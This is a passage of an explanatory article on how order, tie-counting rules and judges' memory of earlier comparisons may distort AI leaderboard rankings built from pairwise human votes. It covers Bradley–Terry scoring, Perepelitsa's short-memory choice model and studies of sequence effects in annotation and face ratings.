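# Order and Memory Effects in Human Comparisons of AI Outputs, and What They Do to Leaderboards

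## How human votes on AI answers become a ranking

Chatbot leaderboards are public tables that rank AI models by the quality of their answers. The best known, Arena, bases its ranking on votes from visitors, who type a question, read answers from two models and pick the better one. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS, and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. People's choices can depend on the order in which they see things and on what they remember of the previous one. Whether such effects change the ranking depends on how the site converts votes into scores.

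Buyers use leaderboards like Arena's to choose models (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*), and developers compete for places on them. In 2025, Arena complained that Meta had not made clear enough that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also uses the votes in its router, Max, which draws on more than five million of them to pick a model for the user. Max became the default option for direct chat in all media in May 2026 (Arena, 2026).

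### From prompt to vote

Arena asks people to compare answers because grades from different people are hard to put on a common scale. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) thought it unlikely that a large crowd would all grade by the same standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

The visitor writes any prompt. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". If neither answer stands out, the visitor can keep chatting with both. The visitor then votes for Model A, for Model B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, from May 2023 to August 2024, about 17% were "both are bad" and nearly 19% were ties. The rest, a little under two thirds, were decisive, meaning they favoured one of the two answers.

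Two details of the current procedure matter for memory effects. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site draws new models after every vote, even within the same chat, so a visitor who votes ten times gets ten separate draws and learns the models' names after each vote. Since May 2026, the leaderboards have also included votes from an experiment, described in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, that turns a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Visitors can skip the vote in these battles, and Arena discards the skips, so the experiment supplies only decisive votes.

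### One score per model

To get from votes to a ranking, Arena gives each model a single number and assumes that the gap between two numbers fixes how often one model beats the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, though Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. If A and B have scores a and b, then

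P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The log-odds of A beating B, which are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing, equal the difference between their scores, a − b. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A's score is one unit higher, its chance is 73%. Adding five to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores.

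A computer estimates the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that would have made the actual votes most probable. At the solution, each model's predicted wins, summed over all its votes, equal its actual wins. Arena also weights the votes so that pairs of models that met often do not count more than pairs that met rarely.

The order of the votes no longer affects this calculation. At first the site used the online version of Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. According to its blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS changed methods because it had the whole history of battles and because most models, unlike chess players, stay the same from one month to the next. A memory effect can therefore enter the ranking only through the judge, the person comparing the answers. If an earlier battle changes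 someone's vote, the fit counts that vote like any other.

Arena still reports scores on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or 173.7 points. A lead of 10 points means a win rate of 51.4%, 50 points means 57.1%, and 100 points means 64.0%. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which runs a similar voting site for 3D modelling, uses the same conversion.

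Small gaps are common near the top. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the company's open-source ranking code, gives an example based on votes released in July 2025. In that example, fourth and ninth place are 12 points apart, which means the higher-ranked model wins 51.8% of the time. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Next to each model's rank, it also shows the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. Those intervals account for chance in who voted on what, but a bias shared by most judges would not widen them.

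### What a single score cannot express

Suppose A beats B in two votes out of three, B beats C in three votes out of five, and nobody has compared A with C. The Bradley–Terry model still implies that A beats C 75% of the time, because the odds multiply: 2 to 1 times 3 to 2 gives 3 to 1. Equivalently, the log-odds add (0.69 + 0.41 = 1.10). *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls this the product rule and describes it as a strong consequence of giving each model a single score.

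The scores can therefore express only transitive preferences, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. They can't represent a cycle, where C beats A instead, because the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A would all have to be positive. In the model these log-odds are a − b, b − c and c − a, which always sum to zero.

Suppose the votes run in a circle, with A beating B 60% of the time, B beating C 60% and C beating A 60%, and each pair getting the same number of votes. Every model wins half its votes overall, so the fit gives all three the same score. The leaderboard would then show a three-way tie, even though voters clearly preferred one model in each pair.

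The restriction also does more than rule out circles. If A is the favourite against B, and B is the favourite against C, then A must beat C at least as often as the favourite wins in the more lopsided of those two pairs. Fang and colleagues refer to this property by its technical name, strong stochastic transitivity. They also point out that n models have n(n − 1)/2 win rates, one for each pair, while the scores supply only n − 1 free numbers to describe them. For the 129 models in Arena's public log up to August 2024, that means 128 numbers for 8,256 pairs.

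Collecting more votes does not help when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. Chiang and colleagues sensibly chose confidence intervals that remain valid in that case, but these intervals surround the best-fitting score, and they can be very narrow even when that score describes some of the pairs badly.

The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of a choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Each option then has a strength, and people choose it in proportion to that strength. A model's Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of its strength. If the three models above have strengths of 6, 3 and 2, people offered only A and B prefer A by 2 to 1. Offered all three, they pick A six times in eleven and B three times in eleven, which is still 2 to 1.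 Bakshi and colleagues note that Arena's votes can test the product rule but not the full axiom, because each battle has only two answers. The axiom also doesn't account for what happened to the chooser a moment ago, whereas in the short-memory model, the subject of the next section, the last outcome can decide the choice.

### Ties and "both are bad"

The formula handles only wins and losses, but more than a third of the votes are neither. In 2023, LMSYS decided to count a tie as half a win and half a loss, and this still appears to be the practice. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this method to Arena, and Arena's changelog lists no change to it through 26 October 2026.

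The LMSYS post gives no separate rule for "both are bad" votes, and other researchers have handled them in different ways. *CoArena* (2026), a rating system for AI agents, counts "both unacceptable" as a tie because the voter preferred neither. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which reanalyses Arena votes, discards the "both bad" votes and halves the ties.

The choice changes the scores a good deal. For example, 100 invented votes on one pair, split roughly as in the Arena log, would be 40 for A, 24 for B, 19 ties and 17 "both are bad".

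| Counting rule | A's share | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Ties and "both are bad" each count as half a win | 58.0% | 56 |
| Ties count as half a win; "both are bad" dropped | 59.6% | 68 |
| Decisive votes only | 62.5% | 89 |

Model A leads under every rule when only two models are compared, but with many models the ranking could depend on how ties are counted, because some pairs tie more often than others. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models.

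Counting a tie as half a win for each model is fair if a tie means that the two models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that it does. They ran four rating systems through three sets of Arena battles in chronological order and had each system predict every result before seeing it. When the systems did not update ratings after draws, predictions improved by a relative 1 to 3% in most cases, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not produce this improvement. They also had a language model grade the difficulty of 3,000 prompts. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, but had almost no connection with how close the two models' ratings were. This suggests that a draw carries more information about the prompt than about the models.

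The Davidson and Rao–Kupper models, both around half a century old, are alternatives to the half-win rule. They give ties their own probability instead of splitting them.

### Three kinds of order effect

Writers use "order effect" for at least three different things, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

A slot effect occurs when, within a single comparison, the judge favours an answer because it is on the left or the right, or because they read it first or second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described this bias in language models used as judges and noted that researchers had also seen it in people. One of the paper's remedies was to assign positions at random, in the hope that over many votes each model would benefit from the favoured slot as often as its rivals. Arena found that its human voters leaned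 towards the left-hand answer in votes from converted one-model chats, and it added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to account for this.

Carry-over occurs when one comparison affects how a judge sees the next. After reading two superb answers, a judge may see two ordinary ones as worse than they would have seemed on their own (contrast) or as better (assimilation). Swapping left and right doesn't remove this effect, because it comes from the previous comparison. Carry-over can change the ranking only if it helps one of the new answers more than the other. If it makes both look equally poor, the judge may still prefer the same one. In Arena's converted chats, models had a related advantage when they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena corrects for that as well, though those votes followed a conversation rather than another vote.

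The frame is the standard a judge brings to a comparison for deciding whether an answer is good or bad. Chen and colleagues write it as a threshold r. If the judge sees the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, they vote "both are bad" when the better of the two falls below r, and otherwise vote for the better one. Suppose two judges see the answers as worth 6 and 5. A judge with a threshold of 4 votes for the first answer and a judge with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though they agree that the first is better. A threshold can drift over months as people get used to better AI, so Chen and colleagues treat it separately from any sudden shift that a single previous battle might cause.

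A shift in judges' frame of reference can still affect the scores through the rule for counting votes. If judges' standards rise, some votes that the better model would have won become "both are bad". Counting those votes as ties moves the two models' scores closer together, even though no judge has changed their mind about which answer is better.

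## A choice model in which only the last outcome is remembered

The Bradley–Terry model gives every option one fixed strength. Misha Perepelitsa studied what happens if a person's latest experience raises or lowers that strength for a single turn. Perepelitsa gives the example of flood insurance, which people rush to buy just after a historic flood and cancel within a few years, though the yearly odds of a flood may not have changed. *RPS(1) preferences* (Perepelitsa, 2019) treated such reactions as an ordinary part of choice and worked out which preferences would follow from them. Later that year, *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa, 2019; published in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 2020) extended the model from two options to any finite number and derived exact formulas for the choice probabilities. Both papers deal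 with gambles for money, so applying them to votes on AI answers takes further assumptions.

### A starting tendency plus the last payoff

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two options, each of which pays a random amount. The person has a starting tendency towards each option, which Perepelitsa sets equal to the option's average utility. In all the examples below, utility is money, so this is the average payoff. After each choice, the payoff just received is added to the tendency of the option that produced it. The other option returns to its starting tendency, however well it paid the time before. The person therefore always knows each option's average payoff but remembers an actual payoff for only one turn.

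The idea of choosing according to remembered payoffs comes from biology, where C. B. Harley proposed the "relative payoff sum" (RPS) rule in 1981. Under this rule, old payoffs fade gradually. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) describes the rule as giving a payoff from n plays ago the weight (1 − μ)^(n+1), where the positive number μ sets how quickly payoffs fade. The short-memory model instead keeps only the last k outcomes, and most of Perepelitsa's results are for k = 1.

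In the first paper's simplest version, the person picks each option with a probability proportional to its current strength, which is its starting tendency plus any payoff it just gave. For example, the options might be a certain $100 and a coin flip for $0 or $200. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would be indifferent between them. Both start at a strength of 100. After the person takes the certain $100, its strength is 200 and the coin flip's is 100, so the person switches one time in three. After a coin flip that paid nothing, both strengths are 100, so the person switches half the time. After a coin flip that paid $200, its strength is 300 and the certain payment's is 100, so the person switches a quarter of the time. On average, the person switches away from the coin flip three times in eight and from the certain $100 only one time in three, so they choose the certain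 $100 more often.

This version breaks down when payoffs can be negative, because a strength below zero can't be turned into a probability. Perepelitsa therefore makes the probability of choosing an option with strength S proportional to e^(S/β). When β is small, the person nearly always takes the stronger option, and when it is large, the choice is close to a coin toss. If payoffs are measured in units of β, so that β equals 1, the rule for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula with current strengths in place of scores, so the log-odds of choosing A equal A's strength minus B's. Each choice therefore follows Bradley–Terry given the strengths at that moment, and the departures come from averaging over many moments with different strengths.

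### From the next choice to the long-run share

If the person has just chosen A and received the payoff R_A, A's strength is m_A + R_A, where m_A is its average payoff, and B's strength is m_B. Averaging over the payoffs A might have produced gives A's leaving probability against B, the chance that someone who chose A last time switches to B next time:

Leaving probability of A against B = E[ 1 / (1 + e^(m_A − m_B + R_A)) ]

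The symbol E stands for the average over A's random payoffs. B's leaving probability against A is the same expression with the letters swapped.

These two numbers are all one needs to predict the long run. The sequence of choices is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present state, and here the state is simply the option chosen last. Suppose A's leaving probability is a, B's is b, and A's long-run share of the choices is p. Once the shares have settled, switches from A to B must be as common as switches from B to A, so p × a = (1 − p) × b. Solving for p gives

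Long-run share of A = b / (a + b)

In the dollar example this is 3/8 divided by the sum of 1/3 and 3/8, or nine choices in 17.

Perepelitsa says that a person prefers A to B if A's long-run share is above one half. By the formula, this happens exactly when A has the lower leaving probability. The first paper makes the same comparison in terms of repeating a choice rather than leaving it, using a person's "average willingness to repeat the same choice".

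A smaller example with the exponential rule shows how much the next choice can differ from the long-run share. Suppose one option pays 1 for certain and the other pays 0 or 2 on a coin flip. Someone who has just flipped the coin switches with probability 0.5 after getting 0 and 0.119 after getting 2, an average of 0.310. Someone who has just taken the certain option switches with probability 0.269. The certain option's long-run share is therefore 53.5%, whichever option the person tried first.

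In a two-option chain, the influence of the starting option is multiplied at each step by 1 − a − b, which is 0.42 here. After one choice, people who started with the certain option are 42 percentage points more likely to pick it than people who started with the coin flip. After five choices, the difference is about one point.

*Markov Stochastic Choice* (Valkanova, 2024) gives the general condition for this kind of forgetting. The chooser in its model looks from item to item, comparing two at a time, and takes whichever item is in view when the process stops. If the chooser can get from any item to any other and has plenty of time, the item seen first has no effect on the final choice. It does have an effect if the process stops early or if the items fall into groups that the chooser never moves between. In the short-memory model, every switch has some chance of happening, so there are no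 such groups, but the first item can still affect a person who makes only two or three choices.

Perepelitsa suggests several possible links between long-run shares and a choice made once. People might learn the statistics of their own behaviour and choose accordingly, or run through the learning process quickly in their heads. With a memory of one outcome, they might also treat other people's single experiences as their own. The second paper calls any such link hypothetical, and the mathematics does not depend on it.

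### The same gamble as a gain and as a loss

Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the small example makes the certain option pay −1 and the coin flip pay −2 or 0. Both averages drop by the same amount, so the difference between the starting tendencies is unchanged. But the last payoff also drops, and it came from only one of the options, so someone who has just lost something is more inclined to try the other.

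| Certain option | Coin flip | Certain option's leaving probability | Coin flip's leaving probability | Long-run preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 0.269 | 0.310 | Certain option, 53.5% |
| 0 | −1 or 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Neither |
| −1 | −2 or 0 | 0.731 | 0.690 | Coin flip, 51.4% |

The reversal comes from the shape of the exponential rule. With equal averages, the chance of leaving an option is 0.500 after a payoff of 0, 0.269 after 1 and 0.119 after 2. Getting 0 instead of 1 therefore raises the chance of leaving by 0.231, while getting 2 instead of 1 lowers it by only 0.150, so the coin flip is chosen less often. Below zero the curve bends the other way. Getting 0 instead of −1 lowers the chance of leaving by 0.231, while getting −2 instead of −1 raises it by only 0.150, so the coin flip is chosen more often.

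Perepelitsa proves this for any gamble whose payoffs all lie on one side of zero. The certain amount that the person would find just as good as the gamble is never more than the gamble's average for gains, and never less for losses. For example, a coin flip for 0 or 2 is worth a certain 0.93 to this chooser, and a coin flip for −2 or 0 is worth −0.93. Perepelitsa points out the similarity to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which describes caution with gains and boldness with losses. In this model, the pattern follows from the frame, which is just the level that counts as zero, and requires no special attitude to risk.

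The size of the effect depends heavily on β. When β is 0.1, as in some of the second paper's graphs, the certain 1 would take 99.98% of choices against the coin flip for 0 or 2, but after the subtraction the coin flip would take 57.1%. Without a measured value of β, the formula can't show whether framing has a small effect or decides nearly every choice.

A payoff of zero also leaves the starting tendencies unchanged, so the last outcome has little effect when an option usually pays nothing. Suppose the options are a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4, with β back at 1. The certain option is chosen 64.0% of the time. If both chances are cut to a fifth, leaving a 20% chance of 3 and a 16% chance of 4, the riskier option, which has the higher average, is chosen 50.2% of the time. This reversal violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing both options with the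 same third possibility should not change which one is preferred. Maurice Allais criticised the axiom in 1953, and Perepelitsa's papers graph where such reversals occur.

A learner can come to prefer certain gains even if it remembers more than the last outcome, so detecting a one-outcome memory requires a more distinctive sign than caution. The simulations in *Learning to deal with risk* used older learning models and also produced cautious choices on average, more strongly for gains than for losses. *Adaptive learning and risk taking* (2007) shows that learners who are neutral about risk may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average because they stop sampling options that have given them bad outcomes. This can happen even if they learn in the best possible way.

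### A preference that runs in a circle

Perepelitsa's papers prove that the model can produce cyclic preferences but give no numerical case. The one below is computed here from the published formula, with β = 1 and three invented options:

- X pays 0.05 for certain.
- Y pays +4 or −4 with equal chance, so its average is 0.
- Z pays −1 with a chance of 0.9 and +14 with a chance of 0.1, so its average is 0.5.

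| Pair | First option's leaving probability | Second option's leaving probability | Long-run preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.475 | 0.501 | X, 51.3% |
| Y and Z | 0.509 | 0.560 | Y, 52.4% |
| Z and X | 0.571 | 0.599 | Z, 51.2% |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these three results.

The circle comes from combining starting tendencies with experience. Each ranks the options consistently on its own, but the two rankings differ. Starting tendencies alone rank the options by average payoff, in the order Z, X, Y. Experience alone ranks them X, Y, Z. If all three had the same starting tendency, the leaving probabilities would be 0.488 for X, 0.500 for Y and 0.658 for Z, whichever rival they faced. Z ranks last because its payoff is disappointing nine times in ten, and the rare 14 can't make up for that, since a payoff can at most reduce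 the chance of leaving to zero.

A rival's starting tendency affects some options much more than others. X's payoff is on the steep part of the curve, where a small change in the rival noticeably changes the probability of leaving. Y's payoffs are on the flat ends, where the person nearly always stays after +4 and nearly always leaves after −4, so a slightly more attractive rival barely changes either probability. When Z replaces the previous rival, the probability of leaving X rises from 0.475 to 0.599, but the probability of leaving Y rises only from 0.501 to 0.509. The probability of leaving Z is 0.56 or 0.57 against either of them. That is lower than for X and higher than for Y, so Z beats X and loses to Y.

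Perepelitsa's published proof works the same way. It starts with two gambles, X and Y, that both average zero and tie with each other, chosen so that X's leaving probability depends more on the rival's starting tendency than Y's does. The third gamble, Z, also averages zero at first and does slightly worse than X on experience. Perepelitsa then raises all of Z's payoffs by a small amount, just enough for Z to tie with X. Such an amount must exist because the two leaving probabilities change smoothly and cross. Z now has a higher average than X and Y, which puts X at a greater disadvantage than Y. Since X ties with Z, Y must beat Z. A small change to the payoffs then turns the two remaining ties into preferences that complete the circle. In the numerical example, that change is X's 0.05.

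In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) find cycles of this kind in a model without memory. They describe a person who deliberates a quarter of the time and then always picks the best option. Otherwise the person chooses by intuition, with probabilities proportional to how attractive each option feels. Suppose deliberation ranks x above y above z, and their intuitive weights are 1, 2 and 3. Then x and y tie, y beats z 55% of the time, and z beats x 56.25% of the time. Either system alone would be transitive, and Masatlioglu and Vu prove that the mixture is too if both systems rank the options the same way. Perepelitsa's model adds its two ingredients together inside the exponential instead of using one or the other for each choice, so this guarantee doesn't carry over directly, but the cycles have a similar source.

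The model also allows cycles with much wider margins than those in the X, Y, Z example. If X pays a certain 5, Y pays 30 with a chance of 0.99 and −2,970 otherwise, and Z pays 33 with a chance of 0.9 and −97 otherwise, the same formula gives X 99.5% against Y, Y 90.9% against Z, and Z 90.9% against X. These payoffs are far larger relative to β than anyone would expect in everyday choices. Still, the formula itself sets no limit on the size of a cycle, so any limit has to come from facts about the payoffs and the scale.

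Even when pairwise choices form a circle, there can be a clear order when people see all the options together. When the original three are offered at once, Perepelitsa's formula for more than two options gives Y 37.1% of choices, Z 34.8% and X 28.2%. Y is now chosen more often than X, although X beat Y when only those two were offered. Adding the third option lowers the chance of repeating X from 52% to 29%, because X's outcomes never make much of an impression. The chance of repeating Y falls only from 50% to 48%, because a recent +4 keeps people choosing Y almost as often against two alternatives as against one.

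Under Luce's axiom, adding Z would not have changed the odds between X and Y. Valkanova identifies a class of Markov chains that obey the axiom, but Valkanova's whole framework assumes that adding an item doesn't change the ratio between the two switching probabilities of any pair. The short-memory model violates this assumption. With only X and Y, the person is slightly more likely to switch from Y to X than from X to Y. With Z present, the probability of switching is 20% from Y to X and 27% from X to Y.

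### Where the model behaves like ordinary preference

A cycle requires both unequal average payoffs and some randomness in the payoffs. If all payoffs are certain, the option with the higher payoff wins every comparison. If the payoffs are random but all options have the same average, each option has one leaving probability that applies against every rival, and the preferences follow the order of those probabilities.

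The model also respects first-order stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for any amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more. Perepelitsa proves that the dominated option never wins. The dominant option has at least as high an average, which makes people less likely to leave it and more likely to leave its rival. Its payoffs are also at least as good at every quantile, and better payoffs always make leaving less likely. Short memory can therefore reverse or scramble preferences only when neither option dominates the other, as with X, Y and Z.

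These effects disappear as memory grows longer. When the person remembers the last k outcomes, Perepelitsa adds to each option's starting tendency the average of the remembered payoffs from that option. As k grows, this average approaches the option's true average, so the option's strength approaches twice its average payoff (once for the starting tendency, once for experience). With fixed strengths, choices again satisfy Luce's axiom, and under the exponential rule they also follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Z would then beat X 71.1% of the time and Y 73.1% of the time, and X would beat Y 52.5% of the time. The frame effect would also disappear, so a certain payment and a coin flip with the same average would each be chosen half the time, wherever the zero point was set.

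Perepelitsa presents this limit informally and doesn't say how long the memory must be. Intermediate cases are harder to compute than the second paper suggests. That paper describes the process as a chain whose state is the list of the last k choices. This is exact for k = 1, because each payoff influences only one choice. With longer memories, a payoff influences several choices in a row, so the state would have to include the payoffs as well.

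The second paper also introduces a weight, α, on the last payoff. At α = 0, experience has no effect, and the person ranks options by their average utility. If α and β both grow very large in a fixed proportion, the starting tendencies stop mattering and only experience affects the choice. Both extremes give a transitive order, so cycles can occur only between these extremes. α is the natural quantity to estimate from data because it measures how far the last outcome moves a person away from settled preferences.

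Other assumptions about forgetting lead to different behaviour. *Reinforcement with Fading Memories* (Xu and Yun, 2019) models a person who receives rewards at a steady average rate while sticking with an option, and who forgets each reward after a random time. The person occasionally chooses again, roughly in proportion to the rewards still remembered. If new choices are so rare that only the latest option's rewards are remembered, the options' long-run shares follow their reward rates. With rates of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and a modest willingness to experiment, the formula gives shares of 36.5%, 28.8%, 21.2% and 13.5%. If choices come quickly compared with forgetting, the best option gets 81% and the other three about 6% each.

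In both cases the option with the highest reward rate comes out ahead and no cycle arises, even though in the first case the person remembers only the latest option. Many rewards arrive between one choice and the next, so luck averages out before the next choice is made. Perepelitsa's results require a short memory of a noisy outcome. The two models also differ on long memory. Xu and Yun add up remembered rewards, so an option chosen often builds up a lead, while Perepelitsa averages them, so being chosen often does not in itself give an option an advantage.

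Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2025), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, assumed that people recall a random subset of their past experiences. If behaviour in their model settles down, it matches a random utility model, the standard tool in economics for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Predictions thus depend on which experiences people forget and how they combine the rest, and "limited memory" alone is too loose an assumption to predict anything.

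### How the model compares with people's choices

Perepelitsa did not test the model on anyone. The second paper examines only the model's properties, leaves open whether the model is empirically valid, and recommends experiments.

Some older experiments come close to the frame example. *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs* (Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 1999) describes a task in which people guessed 500 times which of two events would happen. One event came up 70% of the time, so always guessing it was the best policy. In one group a correct guess earned 4 points and a wrong one 0. In a second group the payoffs were 2 and −2, and in a third 0 and −4. The gap between right and wrong was 4 points in every group, yet people guessed the likelier event less often in the first group than in the other two. The level of the payoffs therefore affected their guesses, as a frame effect requires.

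However, the short-memory model predicts that people do best when nothing can go below zero, whereas the actual participants did worst in that condition. If people start with no leaning towards either event and one point equals one unit of β, the formula predicts that they will guess the likelier event 68.6% of the time in the first group, 65.2% in the second and 56.5% in the third. Changing β changes these percentages but never their order.

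Erev and colleagues then moved the payoffs further from zero. They gave one group 6 points for a correct guess and 2 for a wrong one, and another group −2 and −6. The short-memory formula predicts a large difference between the groups, 69.2% against 51.2%, but they found no significant difference among 28 students. They also found none in a smaller follow-up in which participants saw only their own payoffs, the only information the short-memory chooser uses. In the earlier versions, participants also learned which event had occurred, and so what the other guess would have earned.

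The model also fails to match the pace of learning. In tasks like this, people typically guess the more likely event about 70% of the time after one or two hundred rounds, then slowly move towards always guessing it. Someone who remembered only the last outcome would reach their long-run share of such guesses within about ten rounds and never improve on it. So when people guess repeatedly with money at stake, they evidently remember more than the last outcome.

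## The view that judges' short memory distorts the votes

The assumption that people remember exactly one outcome is a poor description of how they gamble, but this doesn't rule out memory effects in Arena's votes. Someone can remember dozens of earlier rounds and still give the latest one too much weight. Experiments since the 1960s have found that when people judge a series of items, each judgment affects the next. Arena's visitors also judge a series whenever they vote more than once.

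Critics of the votes therefore have a strong case that sequences sway judges, but a much weaker one that this happens as Perepelitsa's short-memory model describes, because a blind voter can't tell which AI model to credit for a good experience.

### Labels that depend on the previous label

The closest relative of Arena voting is annotation, in which online workers label or grade pieces of text for AI research. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, searched four existing datasets for signs that workers' labels depended on the previous item. They predicted each label from the expert answer and from the label that the same worker had just given:

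current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert answer + noise

If workers judge each item on its own, β₁ is zero. After a high label, the next label tends to be high if β₁ is positive and low if it is negative. For binary labels, the equation is logistic, and β₁ is a change in log-odds.

Mathur and colleagues found clear effects in three of the four datasets, but in different directions. In two of the three, workers chose between two labels, judging whether one sentence followed from another or which of two events came first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.17 for the sentences and −0.57 for the events. With a coefficient of −0.57, a worker who would choose a label 50% of the time after using the other one would choose it only 36% of the time after using it. They suggest the cause may be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that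 after a run of one label the other is due. An Arena voter who has picked the left-hand answer three times in a row might likewise feel that the right-hand one is due.

In the third dataset, workers used a 100-point slider to grade how well machine translations kept the meaning of the original. β₁ was positive, at 0.030 for reliable workers and 0.192 for workers whose grades failed the quality checks. Among the reliable workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start. Someone who casts only a few votes on Arena never gets past that early stage.

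To see how bad the problem could get, Mathur and colleagues compared translations that followed a high-scoring one with translations that followed a low-scoring one. The first group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, which they thought was probably enough to change the order of systems in an evaluation. But this gap looks too large to come from the workers alone. The top and bottom thirds of a normal distribution average about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.030 implies a gap of only 0.07. The comparison did not adjust for the quality of the translations being scored, so part of the gap may exist because some good translations happened to follow other good ones.

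Averaging the grades of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12, because everyone saw a given batch in the same order. The proposed remedy is to give each worker a separate random order, so that their errors differ and average out. Mathur and colleagues expected little effect on the ranking of translation systems even in their own data, since the systems' outputs appeared in random order. Arena already has something close to this remedy, because visitors write their own prompts and the site draws models separately for each of them.

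The fourth dataset, in which workers rated the emotions in news headlines, showed no reliable effect once the researchers removed workers who agreed poorly with the experts. Workers gave six other ratings between ratings of the same emotion, which may have removed the influence of the earlier rating.

Judges' standards can also drift over a session without any particular item causing the change. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed about 44,500 annotations of tweets, which people had judged in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language". Fatigue or boredom may explain this, but we can't determine the cause from these data because all annotators of a batch saw the tweets in the same order.

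### Towards the last rating, away from the last face

Researchers have studied these effects most closely with photographs of faces. An attractive face usually also gets a high rating, so it is hard to tell whether the face or its rating influences how people rate the next one.

In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) had one group rate faces in random order and used each face's average rating as its baseline. A second group, 25 women after exclusions, then rated 80 male faces twice on a scale from 1 to 8. The researchers predicted each rating from the current face's baseline, the previous face's baseline and the participant's previous rating. On a standardised scale, a higher previous rating raised the next one with a weight of 0.21, while a higher baseline for the previous face lowered it with a weight of 0.11. The current face's baseline had a weight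 of 0.52, so the previous rating had just over 40% as much influence.

Later experiments in the same paper changed one condition at a time. When participants learned the previous face's value after rating it, the contrast disappeared and the assimilation weakened. Assimilation also weakened when participants answered aloud instead of pressing a key, so part of the effect comes from repeating a movement. When faces alternated with ringtones, the contrast with the previous item disappeared, but ratings still moved towards the previous rating.

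Kramer and Jones (2020), in *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models*, doubted the contrast effect. In five experiments they again found assimilation to the last rating, even with a circular scale that made every answer equally easy to reach with the mouse. But the previous face's baseline and its rating were so closely correlated (about 0.59 in the first experiment) that an equation containing both might give misleading weights. When they left out the last rating, the contrast vanished, both in their own data and in their reanalysis of Huang and colleagues' first experiment.

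The contrast could also have vanished because both effects were real and nearly cancelled. In Kramer and Jones's first experiment, a face with a baseline one point higher received a rating 0.87 points higher, and each point in that rating added 0.23 to the next. The higher baseline therefore raised the next rating by 0.20 indirectly, while lowering it by 0.14 directly. The net effect would be +0.06, and they measured +0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. The net effect may be the one that matters for a leaderboard, since a visitor who sees strong answers normally also judges them.

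Kramer and Pustelnik (2021), in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments*, avoided the statistical problem by testing each influence separately on 62 people. In one task, participants looked at a face for three seconds without rating it, then rated another. The second face's rating fell by 0.14 points for every extra point of attractiveness in the first, so the contrast effect returned. In the other task, participants clicked a number chosen by the computer, then rated a face. The number had almost no influence on the rating (0.02 points per point). An earlier rating may therefore need to be a real judgment to influence the next one. Kramer and Pustelnik also describe an experiment by Pegors and colleagues (2015) in which participants alternated between rating attractiveness and rating how dark someone's hair was, and a high rating for hair darkness was enough to raise the next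 attractiveness rating.

In some experiments with unrated pictures, people liked a picture more after seeing a better one, which is the opposite of contrast. This may be because the researchers showed the first picture more briefly, but timing doesn't explain all the differences between the experiments' results. Similarity may matter too. According to *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (2013), judges' scores for a gymnast moved towards the previous gymnast's when the judges believed that both came from the same country, and otherwise tended to move away. We can therefore expect the previous item to have some effect on graded judgments, but the direction is hard to predict for new material such as AI answers.

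### What people do after a win or a loss

Rating experiments can show that the last item matters, but the short-memory model describes choosing an option and then experiencing the result. Human data on choices of this kind only partly match the model.

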